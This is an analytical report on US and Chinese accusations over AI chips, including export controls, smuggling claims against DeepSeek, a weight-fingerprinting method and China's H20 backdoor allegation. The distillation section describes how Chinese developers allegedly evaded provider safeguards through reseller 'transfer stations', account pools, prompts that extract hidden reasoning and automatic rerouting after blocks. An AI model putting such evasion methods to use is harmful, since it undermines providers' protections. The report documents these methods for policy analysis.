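# United States and Chinese accusations about AI compute: motives, evidence and outside judgment

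## AI compute, export controls and the accusations at issue

The United States and China, the two leading powers in AI, accuse each other of wrongdoing over AI compute, the specialised chips and the data centres housing them that developers use to train and run AI models. A US official says that a Chinese company is training AI models on smuggled American chips, the company denies it, and nobody outside can check. Chinese officials allege that American chips contain hidden functions. Each country treats the other's progress in AI as a matter of national security, and each can gain when other governments believe its accusations, whether or not they are true.

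### Chips, clusters and the H100-equivalent

An AI chip is a processor that performs a very large number of simple multiplications at once, and these make up most of the work of training a neural network. The American company Nvidia designs the best-known AI chips. Developers train a large model on a training cluster, which consists of thousands or tens of thousands of chips that constantly exchange results over a fast network. Running the finished model for users, called inference, also requires AI chips, but it can be done on smaller groups of them in scattered locations.

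Advanced chips are harder to hide than a model's code and training data, which are files that anyone who holds them can easily copy in secret. Only a handful of companies can design and manufacture these chips, and each chip has a serial number and usually a trail of invoices and shipping papers. A cluster also needs a building, cooling equipment and a lot of electricity. An H100, the Nvidia chip released in 2022 that is now the common yardstick, draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need up to 70 megawatts for the chips alone. Measurable traces like these are called observables, and they are the main reason that governments wanting to limit or watch AI development start with compute.

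The traces reveal much less about who is using a chip and for what. A customer in Beijing can rent a chip in a Malaysian data center, and the building looks the same from above whoever is using it. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports that the newsletter asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their compute serves firms headquartered in China, and none would answer.

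Chips differ so much in speed that a plain count of them can mislead. Analysts therefore convert each type into H100-equivalents. They take the chip's peak number of operations per second on eight-bit numbers, a low-precision format common in AI work, and divide it by the same figure for the H100. For a mixed stock the sum is:

H100-equivalents = Σ (number of chips of type *i* × peak speed of type *i* ÷ peak speed of the H100)

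Measured in H100-equivalents, Nvidia's newer B200 counts as about 2.5 and the H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, as about 0.15. ChinaTalk puts Chinese purchases of the H20 at nearly 1.5 million chips, or roughly 224,000 H100-equivalents. Two officials could therefore honestly give very different figures for the same sales.

The unit ignores memory capacity, memory speed and software quality, all of which affect a chip's practical performance. The H20 has unusually fast memory for its arithmetic speed and is arguably better for inference than the H100, even though the H100 scores nearly seven times higher by this measure. The unit also relies on peak speeds from specification sheets, and it is still unclear how closely Chinese chips match theirs.

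ChinaTalk estimates China's total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips abroad that Chinese firms rent, with 90% confidence that the true figure lies between 1.8 and 4.8 million. That is about 14% of the 20 million that the research group Epoch AI attributes to the leading chip designers worldwide. The range is too wide for the estimate to support or rebut an accusation that China has a million hidden H100-equivalents.

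### Export controls on China, 2022 to 2026

Export controls are United States rules that bar the sale of advanced AI chips to China and some other destinations, or require a licence for it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes them. The first broad set, in October 2022, restricted chips by their arithmetic speed and the bandwidth of their connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with two models for China, the A800 and H800, which had roughly the same arithmetic speed as the A100 and H100 but slower connections. BIS restricted both in October 2023 by setting much stricter limits on arithmetic speed. Nvidia then designed the H20 to meet those limits and sold it in China until April 2025, when the US government began to require a licence.

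Washington has since reversed itself twice. In July 2025 it told Nvidia it would license the H20 after all. In December 2025 President Donald Trump said approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which has more than six times the H20's arithmetic speed, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government. Few sales seem to have followed. On 20 November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and spoke of "a paucity of orders" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He attributed this to China's effort to build up its own chip industry. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, remains off limits.

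Because of these changes, the presence of a chip in China proves little by itself. An H800 in a Shanghai data centre may be contraband or a lawful purchase from the spring of 2023, and it takes a dated invoice to tell which.

Renting chips was a separate gap in the controls, which applied to shipping them. The Republican congressman Michael Lawler told Congress that the controls did not cover remote access, so China could use chips through the cloud that it could not import. BIS moved to close the gap on 16 November 2026. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes the measure as an interim final rule aimed chiefly at third-party data centres. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that overseas data centres serving companies in China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and some other countries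 must now identify their end users. The rule also adds licensing requirements for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion, the movement of controlled chips from a permitted buyer or country to a forbidden one. Tang reports that the rule took effect immediately, while *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives 19 November.

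The statement "Chinese engineers are using 50,000 banned chips" could have been accurate in October 2026 without describing a breach of the export rules, if the engineers were renting chips located in Malaysia. The same arrangement might be a violation a month later.

### Three kinds of accusation

The accusations at issue come in three kinds, and the evidence that would settle one is often useless for another.

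Some accusations allege a **breach of one state's own law**, typically through smuggling. Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based company that supplies computing power to Chinese firms from data centres in Southeast Asia, is suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek is alleged to have obtained Blackwell chips. The law is American. China never agreed to it, and a Chinese buyer can break it without breaking any Chinese law. Tracing who sold particular chips, where they went and when would settle these accusations. Washington makes most of them because American companies design the chips and American law restricts them.

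**Hidden functions in hardware.** A backdoor is a concealed feature that would let an outsider locate a chip, read its data or switch it off. Chinese regulators raised this fear about the H20 in 2025. The claim concerns the chip's design, not where the chips are or how many there are, so a laboratory with a single chip could in principle find the circuit or code responsible. Finding a backdoor would be much stronger evidence than failing to find one, because a modern AI chip contains tens of billions of transistors and its behaviour also depends on software that the maker can update. The accusation comes mainly from China, because it buys American chips and the United States buys hardly any Chinese ones.

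**Breach of an agreement limiting compute.** Suppose the two countries each promised to keep no more than a certain number of H100-equivalents, or to declare every cluster above a certain size. Either could then accuse the other of exceeding the national limit or hiding a cluster. Tracing one smuggled crate would not prove either accusation. The accused state would also want a way to show that there are no excess chips or undeclared clusters anywhere on its territory.

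Smuggling and backdoor accusations exist today. The treaty accusation is hypothetical, because no agreement limits either country's compute.

### What the two governments have agreed

Official talks on AI between the two countries are recent and limited. The last round before 2026 was in May 2024, as Xiao notes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed to start a new intergovernmental dialogue at their May 2026 meeting in Beijing, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials held the first session in September, during a round of trade talks. The session became public through a Chinese Commerce Ministry briefing, which Global Times reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

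Later that month, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two leaders agreed on a continuing dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and on a channel for notifying each other of AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese State Council announced an "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November 2026". The White House also stated that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", which is hard to reconcile with the Chinese wording published a day later. The discrepancy is trivial, but outsiders have no way to resolve it, even though it concerns what the two leaders agreed that same week.

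The incident channel is still mostly undefined. Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define an incident. EconoTimes reports in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that neither government has explained who will staff the channel or what the recipient should do after an alert. The same article cites Christopher LaRoche, who argues that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

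Bessent described the channel as a way for each government to warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. Even if well run, it would not provide verification, because as announced it does not require either government to declare chips or allow inspections. The Moscow–Washington hotline of 1963 did not count missiles either. Missile counting came with later arms treaties, which relied on satellites and, from the late 1980s, also on inspectors at the sites. The current US administration has shown little interest in a similar second step on AI. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that dialogue must not drift into global governance and rejected "a globalist scheme of control", Stan reported.

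Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, for about an hour, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific summit. Disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). US officials had said beforehand that Trump would not raise Nvidia, including an allegation, which Beijing denies, that a woman close to the company's former chief executive was a Chinese spy (Stan, 2026, *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*). Bessent told CNBC the next day that both leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. Neither side has explained how this would work in practice (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). A foreign government cannot see whether a human approved a given order, and Bessent described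 no procedure for checking. The pledge also places no limit on compute, so it provides no new basis for accusations about chips.

It remains unconfirmed whether the exchange due in November took place. On 8 October a reporter asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry when the dialogue would first meet, and spokesperson Mao Ning referred the question to the responsible department, according to the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn (*中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*). By 17 November the governments had still not announced a separate date. Bessent had said a week earlier that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026), so the two sides may count their talks there as the exchange. They may also have held a working session without announcing it, since the September session was disclosed only in a trade briefing. The leaders expect to meet again in December,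 at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Cheap talk, verifiable evidence and motivated accusers

For now, each government has only the other's statements to go on, and outsiders have only the statements of both. A statement is cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and the audience cannot check it. An example is an official who tells reporters that the rival has a secret training cluster but gives no location. The claim may be true and based on excellent intelligence, but the audience cannot tell from the statement alone.

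Evidence is verifiable if others can check it without trusting the party that presents it. If the official publishes the cluster's coordinates, any government that can buy a satellite image can look for the building and its cooling plant. Whether evidence is verifiable also depends on who receives it. Nvidia can compare a list of chip serial numbers with its own sales records, but a Brazilian ministry that receives the same list has to trust either the party that presented it or Nvidia.

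A motivated accuser is a state that gains from making an accusation even if the accusation is false. For example, a government that wants its companies to buy domestic chips benefits from a report of backdoors in foreign ones whether or not the backdoors exist. Having a motive does not make the accusation false, and a state that badly wants to find smuggling will probably look harder for it than anyone else and may well find it first. But such a state would also be tempted to make accusations with weak evidence or none, so its accusation alone is weaker evidence than the same accusation from a party with nothing to gain. The United States and China are both motivated accusers, though they stand to gain different things.

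## What the United States gains by accusing China

American officials who want tighter export controls can use almost any report of Chinese cheating as an argument for them. On 23 February 2026 a senior Trump administration official, speaking anonymously, accused DeepSeek of training its next model on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) reported the claim and reactions from two people who had worked on technology policy in the Biden White House. Chris McGuire said it showed the danger of exporting any AI chips to China. Saif Khan said China's reliance on smuggled Blackwells showed how few good chips it could make, so approving the weaker H200 would be "a lifeline". Both remarks are arguments against licensing the H200, McGuire's because Chinese firms cheat and Khan's because they are short of chips. McGuire,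 a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, had already argued for keeping the controls after Trump approved the H200 in December.

John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026), had used DeepSeek similarly a month earlier to put pressure on Nvidia. In a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, he cited internal Nvidia records showing that the company's staff had helped DeepSeek train its V3 model more efficiently. He conceded that DeepSeek was on no American blacklist at the time and that no public information identified it as a military contractor. Moolenaar concluded that exporters cannot reliably tell civilian customers from military ones, and that Commerce should strictly enforce its conditions on H200 sales even if that blocked every sale.

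Accusations also help to explain Chinese successes that might otherwise count against the controls. DeepSeek reported that training V3, released in December 2024, took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. That is about 57 days on the 2,048 chips it disclosed, or about $5.6 million at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, excluding staff, data and failed experiments. Many commentators concluded that the controls had failed, or that good models no longer needed large numbers of the best chips. Gregory Allen, a think-tank analyst, told Congress in 2025 that the first conclusion had some merit but the second was wrong. If DeepSeek had also used smuggled chips or copied skills from American models, its achievement would look smaller and the controls would look more effective.

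Enforcement agencies also have an interest in these accusations, because smuggling cases support requests for more investigators, although a long list of unsolved cases can raise questions about how an agency spent its last budget. This motive is an inference from how agencies compete for money. Moolenaar's letter asked Commerce for guidance, new rules and a briefing, but not funds.

Many of the chips pass through allies' territory or sit in their data centres. Accusations involving shell companies in Southeast Asia give Washington a reason to ask governments there for inspections. The licensing rules of November 2026 for Malaysia, Thailand and others are based on the same suspicion.

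American AI developers compete directly with the firms they accuse. Anthropic published accusations against three Chinese laboratories on the same day the official spoke to Reuters, and used them to argue for chip controls. Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) notes that the company has consistently favoured such controls. A competitor's complaint may still be accurate, and these companies are best placed to notice misuse of their own models.

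### Reasons to keep quiet

Nvidia loses from the same accusations. When Washington restricted H20 exports to China in April 2025, the company took a $5.5 billion charge, Fortune (2025) reported. In February 2026 Nvidia's Jensen Huang and the White House AI czar, David Sacks, were arguing that selling advanced chips to China discourages Huawei and other Chinese companies from working harder to catch up. A smuggling scandal makes it harder to argue this to Congress. The US government also has money at stake, because it receives a share of the revenue from licensed H200 sales.

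Officials who report smuggling also admit that the controls are being evaded. The Commerce Department, which enforces them, did not respond when Reuters asked about the Blackwell claim. Accusing China of distillation, or training one AI model on the outputs of another, involves no such admission, because the weakness is in private companies' checks on their customers.

Summits give the United States another reason for restraint. On 23 April 2026, three weeks before Trump's visit to Beijing, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios sent federal agencies a memo accusing entities, mostly Chinese, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* warned that the accusation could complicate the trip. Kratsios promised to share intelligence with American companies and help them build defences. The memo did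 not mention strengthening chip controls, which *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (Uren, 2026) considers the government's most effective tool. Uren guesses that the White House did not want a row over chips to upset the summit.

| Date | Accuser | Charge | Pending at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 January 2026 | Chairman of the House China committee | Nvidia helped DeepSeek, whose models the Chinese military now uses | How strictly Commerce would apply its H200 conditions |
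| 23 February 2026 | Unnamed senior official | DeepSeek trained on Blackwell chips | Whether DeepSeek could buy H200s |
| 23 April 2026 | White House science adviser | Mostly Chinese entities distil American models | Trump's visit to Beijing in May |
| 8 September 2026 | Three US security agencies | Six named Chinese companies distil American models | Xi's state visit to Washington later that month |

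In these four cases, the accusations about chips came while Washington was deciding on licences, and the ones made shortly before a summit were about distillation. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, and the pattern did not hold in November 2026, when BIS tightened its rules on overseas data centres three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

The speaker's faction may matter more than the date. The official who spoke in February could have been a hawk trying to block the H200 licences, or could have favoured sales. An admission from someone who favoured sales would deserve more belief, because people seldom invent facts that hurt their own side. Because the official was anonymous, outsiders could not tell the motive or how much to discount the claim.

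### The Blackwell allegation against DeepSeek

Unnamed officials had accused DeepSeek before. In June 2025 one at least cited documents, telling Reuters that procurement records of the Chinese military and its suppliers mentioned the company more than 150 times. Reuters could not verify the records, and China's Defence Ministry called the claim a "slander and smear", according to *China refutes report linking AI firm to military use* (Jiang, 2025). In October 2025 the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, published a report that cited Chinese military procurement records on DeepSeek, and Moolenaar's letter draws on it. The uses Moolenaar lists include military hospitals and units that plan defence mobilisation, which are military but not closely related to weapons.

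The claim about Blackwell chips first appeared in the press on 10 December 2025, two days after Trump's H200 decision, when the technology news site The Information reported from unnamed sources that DeepSeek was using smuggled Blackwells to develop its next model. According to Bloomberg Law's summary of the story, *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), the smugglers first installed the chips in data centres in countries that allow their sale. After companies that develop server equipment had inspected the sites, the smugglers took the machines apart and shipped them to China. DIGITIMES (2025) adds that shell companies in Southeast Asia bought the servers and that some chips crossed borders in suitcases. The smugglers reportedly preferred eight-chip servers to the GB200 NVL72, a 72-chip rack, because the smaller machines are easier to smuggle.

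Nvidia replied that it had seen no substantiation of "phantom datacenters" and had received no tips about them. In the full statement, which Tom's Hardware published, the company called such smuggling "far-fetched" and said it pursues any tip. Gizmodo remarked on how specific the denial was. It covered only sham sites that smugglers build to deceive Nvidia and later move elsewhere, and did not address whether DeepSeek had obtained Blackwell chips some other way. Nvidia had reason to play the story down, because it regained part of the Chinese market that week. Alleyne (2025), in *Nvidia Denies ‘Far-Fetched’ Claims as Chip-Smuggling Allegations Target China’s DeepSeek*, points out that large-scale smuggling was not far-fetched in itself, since US prosecutors had just exposed a case involving more than $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. DeepSeek did not respond to requests for comment.

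The official who spoke in February added that the Blackwells were probably at DeepSeek's data centre in Inner Mongolia, a Chinese region larger than France and Germany together. The official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. Governments have good reasons to protect intelligence sources, but the refusal left outsiders unable to check the chip type or the location. DeepSeek again did not respond, and this time Nvidia declined to comment. The Chinese embassy in Washington objected to the "expansive use of export controls" and to politicising trade, but did not address whether the chips were in Inner Mongolia.

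The official also predicted that DeepSeek would remove the technical indicators that might reveal its use of American chips. This may have been a sensible forecast, since a company with contraband chips would have reason to hide them. But it also meant that finding no signs of Blackwell chips in the new model would not count against the accusation, while finding them would confirm it.

Missing traces could also have had an innocent explanation. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026) describes DeepSeek as the Chinese laboratory most expected to prove that domestic chips were good enough. DeepSeek therefore had a reason to play down even Nvidia chips that it had bought lawfully. Testing the accusation required a method that could also have produced evidence in DeepSeek's favour, for example by showing that it had used only older chips.

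### V4's hardware

DeepSeek released the model, V4, on 23 April 2026 in a larger Pro version and a smaller Flash version, together with a technical report. Much of the report's hardware detail concerned Chinese chips. A Chinese technology blogger translated by ChinaTalk highlighted a four-bit number format, which V4 uses for inference and for post-training, the refinement after a model's main training. DeepSeek had also written low-level code that developers can adapt to several makers' chips, and one component already ran on Huawei's Ascend processors. The blogger noted that training still used Nvidia's ecosystem. In a footnote to the release announcement, DeepSeek said that a shortage of high-end compute was limiting the Pro service and that it expected to cut prices once Huawei shipped its Ascend 950 systems in volume.

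At the time, informed observers thought V4 was made with older chips. ChinaTalk wrote that DeepSeek was stuck with Hoppers, the Nvidia generation that includes the H100 and H800. According to Uren, DeepSeek tried and failed to train V4 on Huawei's Ascend chips, then went back to Nvidia for training and used Huawei's chips to run the finished model. Uren does not say which Nvidia chips DeepSeek used. The four-bit format does not settle the question either, because Nvidia's Blackwell and Huawei's Ascend 950 both support it.

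On 12 November, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* reported a better test. It looked for traces of hardware in the published weights of AI models, the numbers a model learns in training. Before training, a developer fills the model with random numbers, which the chip generates from a starting value called the seed. The pattern of these numbers depends partly on how many processor cores the chip has. Two Blackwell chips, the B200 and B300, have 148 cores, while the GB200 and GB300 have 152. Training changes the numbers but leaves faint traces of the originals. The researchers recovered these traces and searched roughly 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout for one that would reproduce them.

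In a search that large, the best match arising by chance should be about 8 standard deviations above the noise. For the six Chinese models that the researchers attribute to Blackwell, the strongest matches were 49 to 1,385 standard deviations above it. DeepSeek's V4-Flash matched the B200 or B300, and its V4-Pro matched the GB200 or GB300. The method was also right about all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. It could have cleared DeepSeek, since the newest models the researchers could read from Alibaba, Zhipu and Tencent all matched Hopper. Specially configured AMD chips, which also need a US licence for export to China, could in principle leave the same pattern. The researchers ruled them out for V4-Flash and consider them very unlikely for V4-Pro. Because the weights are public, other specialists can repeat the work without trusting Unemployment Labs or the US government.

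The fingerprint shows which chip created the starting numbers. It does not prove that the same kind of chip did the pre-training, the long main phase in which a model learns from trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). DeepSeek could have started V4 on a single Blackwell and trained it on thousands of Hoppers, though it is hard to see why it would. Unemployment Labs assumes that it did not, and estimates the size of the cluster from the amount of arithmetic involved:

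chips ≈ (6 × active parameters × training tokens) ÷ (peak speed per chip × 0.35 × length of run)

Active parameters are the weights that the model uses for each token, and the researchers assume that the chips achieved 0.35 of their peak speed. They estimate that a V4-Pro run of two to three months would have required 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells, with an outer range of 750 to 6,000. The same calculation for V3 gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek disclosed.

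The weights also don't show where the chips were. Until November 2026, Chinese companies could rent Blackwells abroad without breaching the export rules. Unemployment Labs cites a Wall Street Journal report of about 36,000 going to Malaysia for ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. Renting might explain V4-Pro better than The Information's account does, since the GB200 and GB300 usually come in the large racks that the smugglers supposedly avoided.

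Large racks have reached China, however. On 27 November The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reported on loan documents that Bloomberg had reviewed. A Shanghai company had offered a GB300 NVL72 rack, identified by serial number, as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan, about $14 million. A second company's papers described a GB200 server at the same data centre. An NVL72 rack can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms, and Jensen Huang once claimed that these systems were too big to smuggle. Neither company had any reason to help Washington make its case, though a borrower may exaggerate its collateral. The site has ties to Megaspeed, the supplier suspected of diversion, but the papers do not connect it to DeepSeek.

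Nvidia now plays down the scale of smuggling instead of doubting that it happens. In October 2026, the company responded to a report of B300 chips in state-owned China Telecom's network by calling it "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*.

The unnamed official was therefore probably right that DeepSeek had used Blackwells, whatever the official's motive. It was a mistake to dismiss the claim in February because of its source. But the alleged violation depends on whether the chips were in China, and the only two reports of them there, the official's and The Information's, rely on unnamed sources.

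### Distillation and the companies' logs

The US government has given far more detail about distillation. On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distillation. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists the allegations against each company, including that Moonshot used outputs from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model.

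The agencies also said that Chinese developers bought access through "transfer stations", grey-market resellers that make requests hard to trace, and spread their traffic over pools of accounts with similar payment details. The developers allegedly wrote prompts that got models to write out the step-by-step reasoning that American companies try to keep hidden. MiniMax redirected its requests to a newly released Claude model within 24 hours. When a provider blocked one route, the traffic switched automatically to another, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

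Unlike the official in February, the three agencies made the accusation under their own names, so they can lose credibility if it proves false. Their claims are specific enough for the six accused companies to answer, but none responded to requests for comment. The agencies were cautious about Beijing's role, writing that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", and SecureWorld notes that they presented no direct evidence of state direction. Accusers who cared only about damaging China would probably have claimed more. But the advisory also refers to two White House memoranda, which SecureWorld sees as a sign that it is part of a broader policy campaign.

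At least one part of the case looks weaker once the release dates are checked. The agencies called DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for V3 misleading because it left out the cost of data that DeepSeek had obtained by distillation. But most of the American models that SecureWorld lists as DeepSeek's targets, including Claude 3.7 and GPT-5, came out after V3's release in December 2024, so their outputs could have gone into later updates but not into the original V3. Only some versions of GPT-4 on that list are old enough to have been used for the original.

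Much of the evidence for distillation is in the American companies' own access logs, which record which account sent which request and when. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach alone, so the accusation depends on linking the accounts to one another. Anthropic linked them through IP addresses, request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure and reports from industry partners, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns*.

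Even complete logs would show only who asked for the answers. To prove that a laboratory trained on those answers, an investigator would also need its training data, which is in China. A foreign government cannot check the American logs either. Anthropic has good reason not to publish them, because they contain customers' data and clues to how it detects abuse. A company that keeps its own logs could also, in principle, edit them.

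Similar reports from competitors make the accusation somewhat more credible. OpenAI warned US lawmakers about DeepSeek in February, and Google disclosed a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against its Gemini models. The three companies probably didn't all invent the same problem, but all are American and would gain from restrictions on Chinese competitors. Their complaints about copying are also awkward because, as CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes, American AI developers face lawsuits from authors, artists and media organisations over their own training data.

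Distillation matters to the dispute over chips because it can make up for a shortage of them. A laboratory that copies good answers needs fewer costly experiments to find its own, which may partly explain how Chinese developers stay close to American ones with less compute. Just Security argues that China's apparent efficiency gains did not come from engineering alone. This explanation is a problem for supporters of chip controls, because a shortage of chips does less harm to a laboratory that can copy. According to TechInformed, Anthropic responds that distillation on this scale itself takes significant compute, so limits on chips also limit distillation.

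That is more convincing for training than for collecting the answers, because the American company's chips generate them. The copying laboratory still has to pre-train a capable model before the answers are much use, and then train it further on them. How much distillation contributed to V4 or Kimi K3 is unknown, and finding out would require training the same model again without the copied data. Chinese developers still seem to need the chips. The Business Times reports that Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to stretch to 12 or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad.

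## What China gains by accusing the United States

Chinese officials make accusations about American chips that Chinese companies still want to buy or rent. A warning that these chips are dangerous also applies to those already running in Chinese data centres, so it can hurt Chinese companies as well as American ones. Beijing has four reasons to make such accusations anyway.

The accusations let China explain every American restriction as an attempt to contain a rival. On that explanation, it hardly matters whether a particular Chinese company smuggled chips. In October 2026, after Washington ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products, the Commerce Ministry called the order discriminatory and said it overstretched the concept of national security, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions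 "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that on 17 November Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun made the same complaint about the new American rule on overseas data centres. He also called the rule "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning that the United States applies its own law in other countries. In the remarks Xinhua reported, Guo did not dispute the risk of diversion that BIS had given as its reason for the rule. The complaint has some basis, since the controls do exist to keep the best chips from China, but smuggling can still be a real problem.

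Security warnings also help Chinese chipmakers. Many Chinese developers have built their software around Nvidia's chips and would lose time by switching, so a subsidy for domestic chips may not persuade them. A warning gives them another reason to switch, because a manager who buys hardware that the authorities have called unsafe takes a personal risk. Advisor Perspectives (2025) reported that shares in the Chinese chip designer Cambricon rose by as much as 20% in a day in August 2025, when news spread that Beijing was discouraging purchases of Nvidia's H20.

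China can also use accusations as bargaining chips. In September 2025 a Chinese regulator found that Nvidia had violated antitrust law in connection with its $6.9 billion purchase of the networking company Mellanox. American and Chinese officials were in trade talks in Madrid that week, and Fortune (2025) reported that analysts saw the finding as extra leverage. The regulator had opened the case the previous December, days after Washington restricted sales of advanced memory chips. An analyst at the research firm TechInsights told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that China's curbs on Nvidia were "a signaling tool" about what was open to negotiation.

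This leverage has probably weakened since. Nvidia forecast revenue of about $130 billion for its current quarter without assuming any sales of data-centre chips to China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Shutting the company out of China would now take away little that its investors were counting on, although an offer to let it back in could still be valuable.

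Beijing also wants support from developing countries. In a statement on 9 September 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) argued that distillation narrows development gaps and accused Washington of reserving AI resources for a handful of companies. The Fudan University essay *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) makes a similar appeal to the Global South, in which it includes China.

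China's appeal to other countries comes with cheap products. DeepSeek's V4-Pro costs $3.48 per million output tokens, according to the essay, well below the price of comparable American models, and anyone can download the weights. An Indonesian ministry that runs its services on such a model has reason to dislike an American campaign against the developer. The US State Department has also been lobbying foreign governments, and told its embassies to raise Chinese distillation with their hosts, according to a Reuters report cited in the essay.

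### The H20 backdoor allegation

China's best-known accusation about AI hardware dates from 31 July 2025, when the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over its H20 chip. The Trump administration had cleared the H20 for sale in China again about two weeks earlier. Ten days before the summons, the Ministry of State Security had warned on social media that foreign chips might contain backdoors, and suggested using domestic chips in key confidential posts.

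Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the regulator's short statement in full. The regulator said that serious security problems in Nvidia's chips had recently come to light, that American lawmakers had called for "tracking and location" features in exported chips, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking and "remote shutdown" was already mature. It therefore told Nvidia to explain the risks from "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in H20s sold to China and to submit supporting documents. It did not name the experts or say where they had made these remarks. The official English version, Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), is more cautious and says only that Nvidia's chips "have been alleged" to pose serious risks.

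The regulator never said that anyone had found a tracking circuit or a shutdown command in an H20. Calling a technology mature means that Nvidia could build it, or perhaps has built it into some product. But when the regulator demanded documents, it took the backdoor risk for granted and left Nvidia to disprove it. A reader could easily conclude that the regulator had examined the chip.

The fear had a basis in American politics. In May 2025 a Republican and a Democrat in the House introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require advanced exported chips to carry mechanisms for detecting smuggling. The White House's AI Action Plan, published the week before the summons, recommended exploring "new and existing location verification features" to keep chips out of countries of concern. The word "existing" helped the regulator's argument, though the plan's passage did not identify any chip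 with such features. American agencies had also sought hidden access before. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor "Kill Switch" in AI Chips* notes that the security company RSA accepted a $10 million contract to include a component in its products that gave the NSA a backdoor.

All this supports the claim that American politicians wanted tracking in exported chips, and makes a secret function conceivable, but it is not evidence that the H20 contained one. If anything, the bill is slight evidence against it, because Congress would have little reason to require tracking in chips that Washington could already track. That argument applies only to functions Congress knew about, and an intelligence agency could have arranged a secret one and told hardly anybody.

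Nvidia denied the allegation the same day. A spokesperson told the Associated Press that its chips had no backdoors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them" (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*). In a later blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia argued that nobody should build such functions and that a kill switch would be a gift to hackers. It cited as an example the Clipper Chip, a 1993 NSA encryption device that gave the government a way to read messages and turned out to have serious flaws. CPO Magazine thought this part of the post was meant more for lawmakers in Washington than for Beijing.

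Nvidia's denial could not settle the matter either, because the company had billions of dollars of sales to protect. The denial still carries some weight, because Nvidia would have lost customers far beyond China if someone had proved it false.

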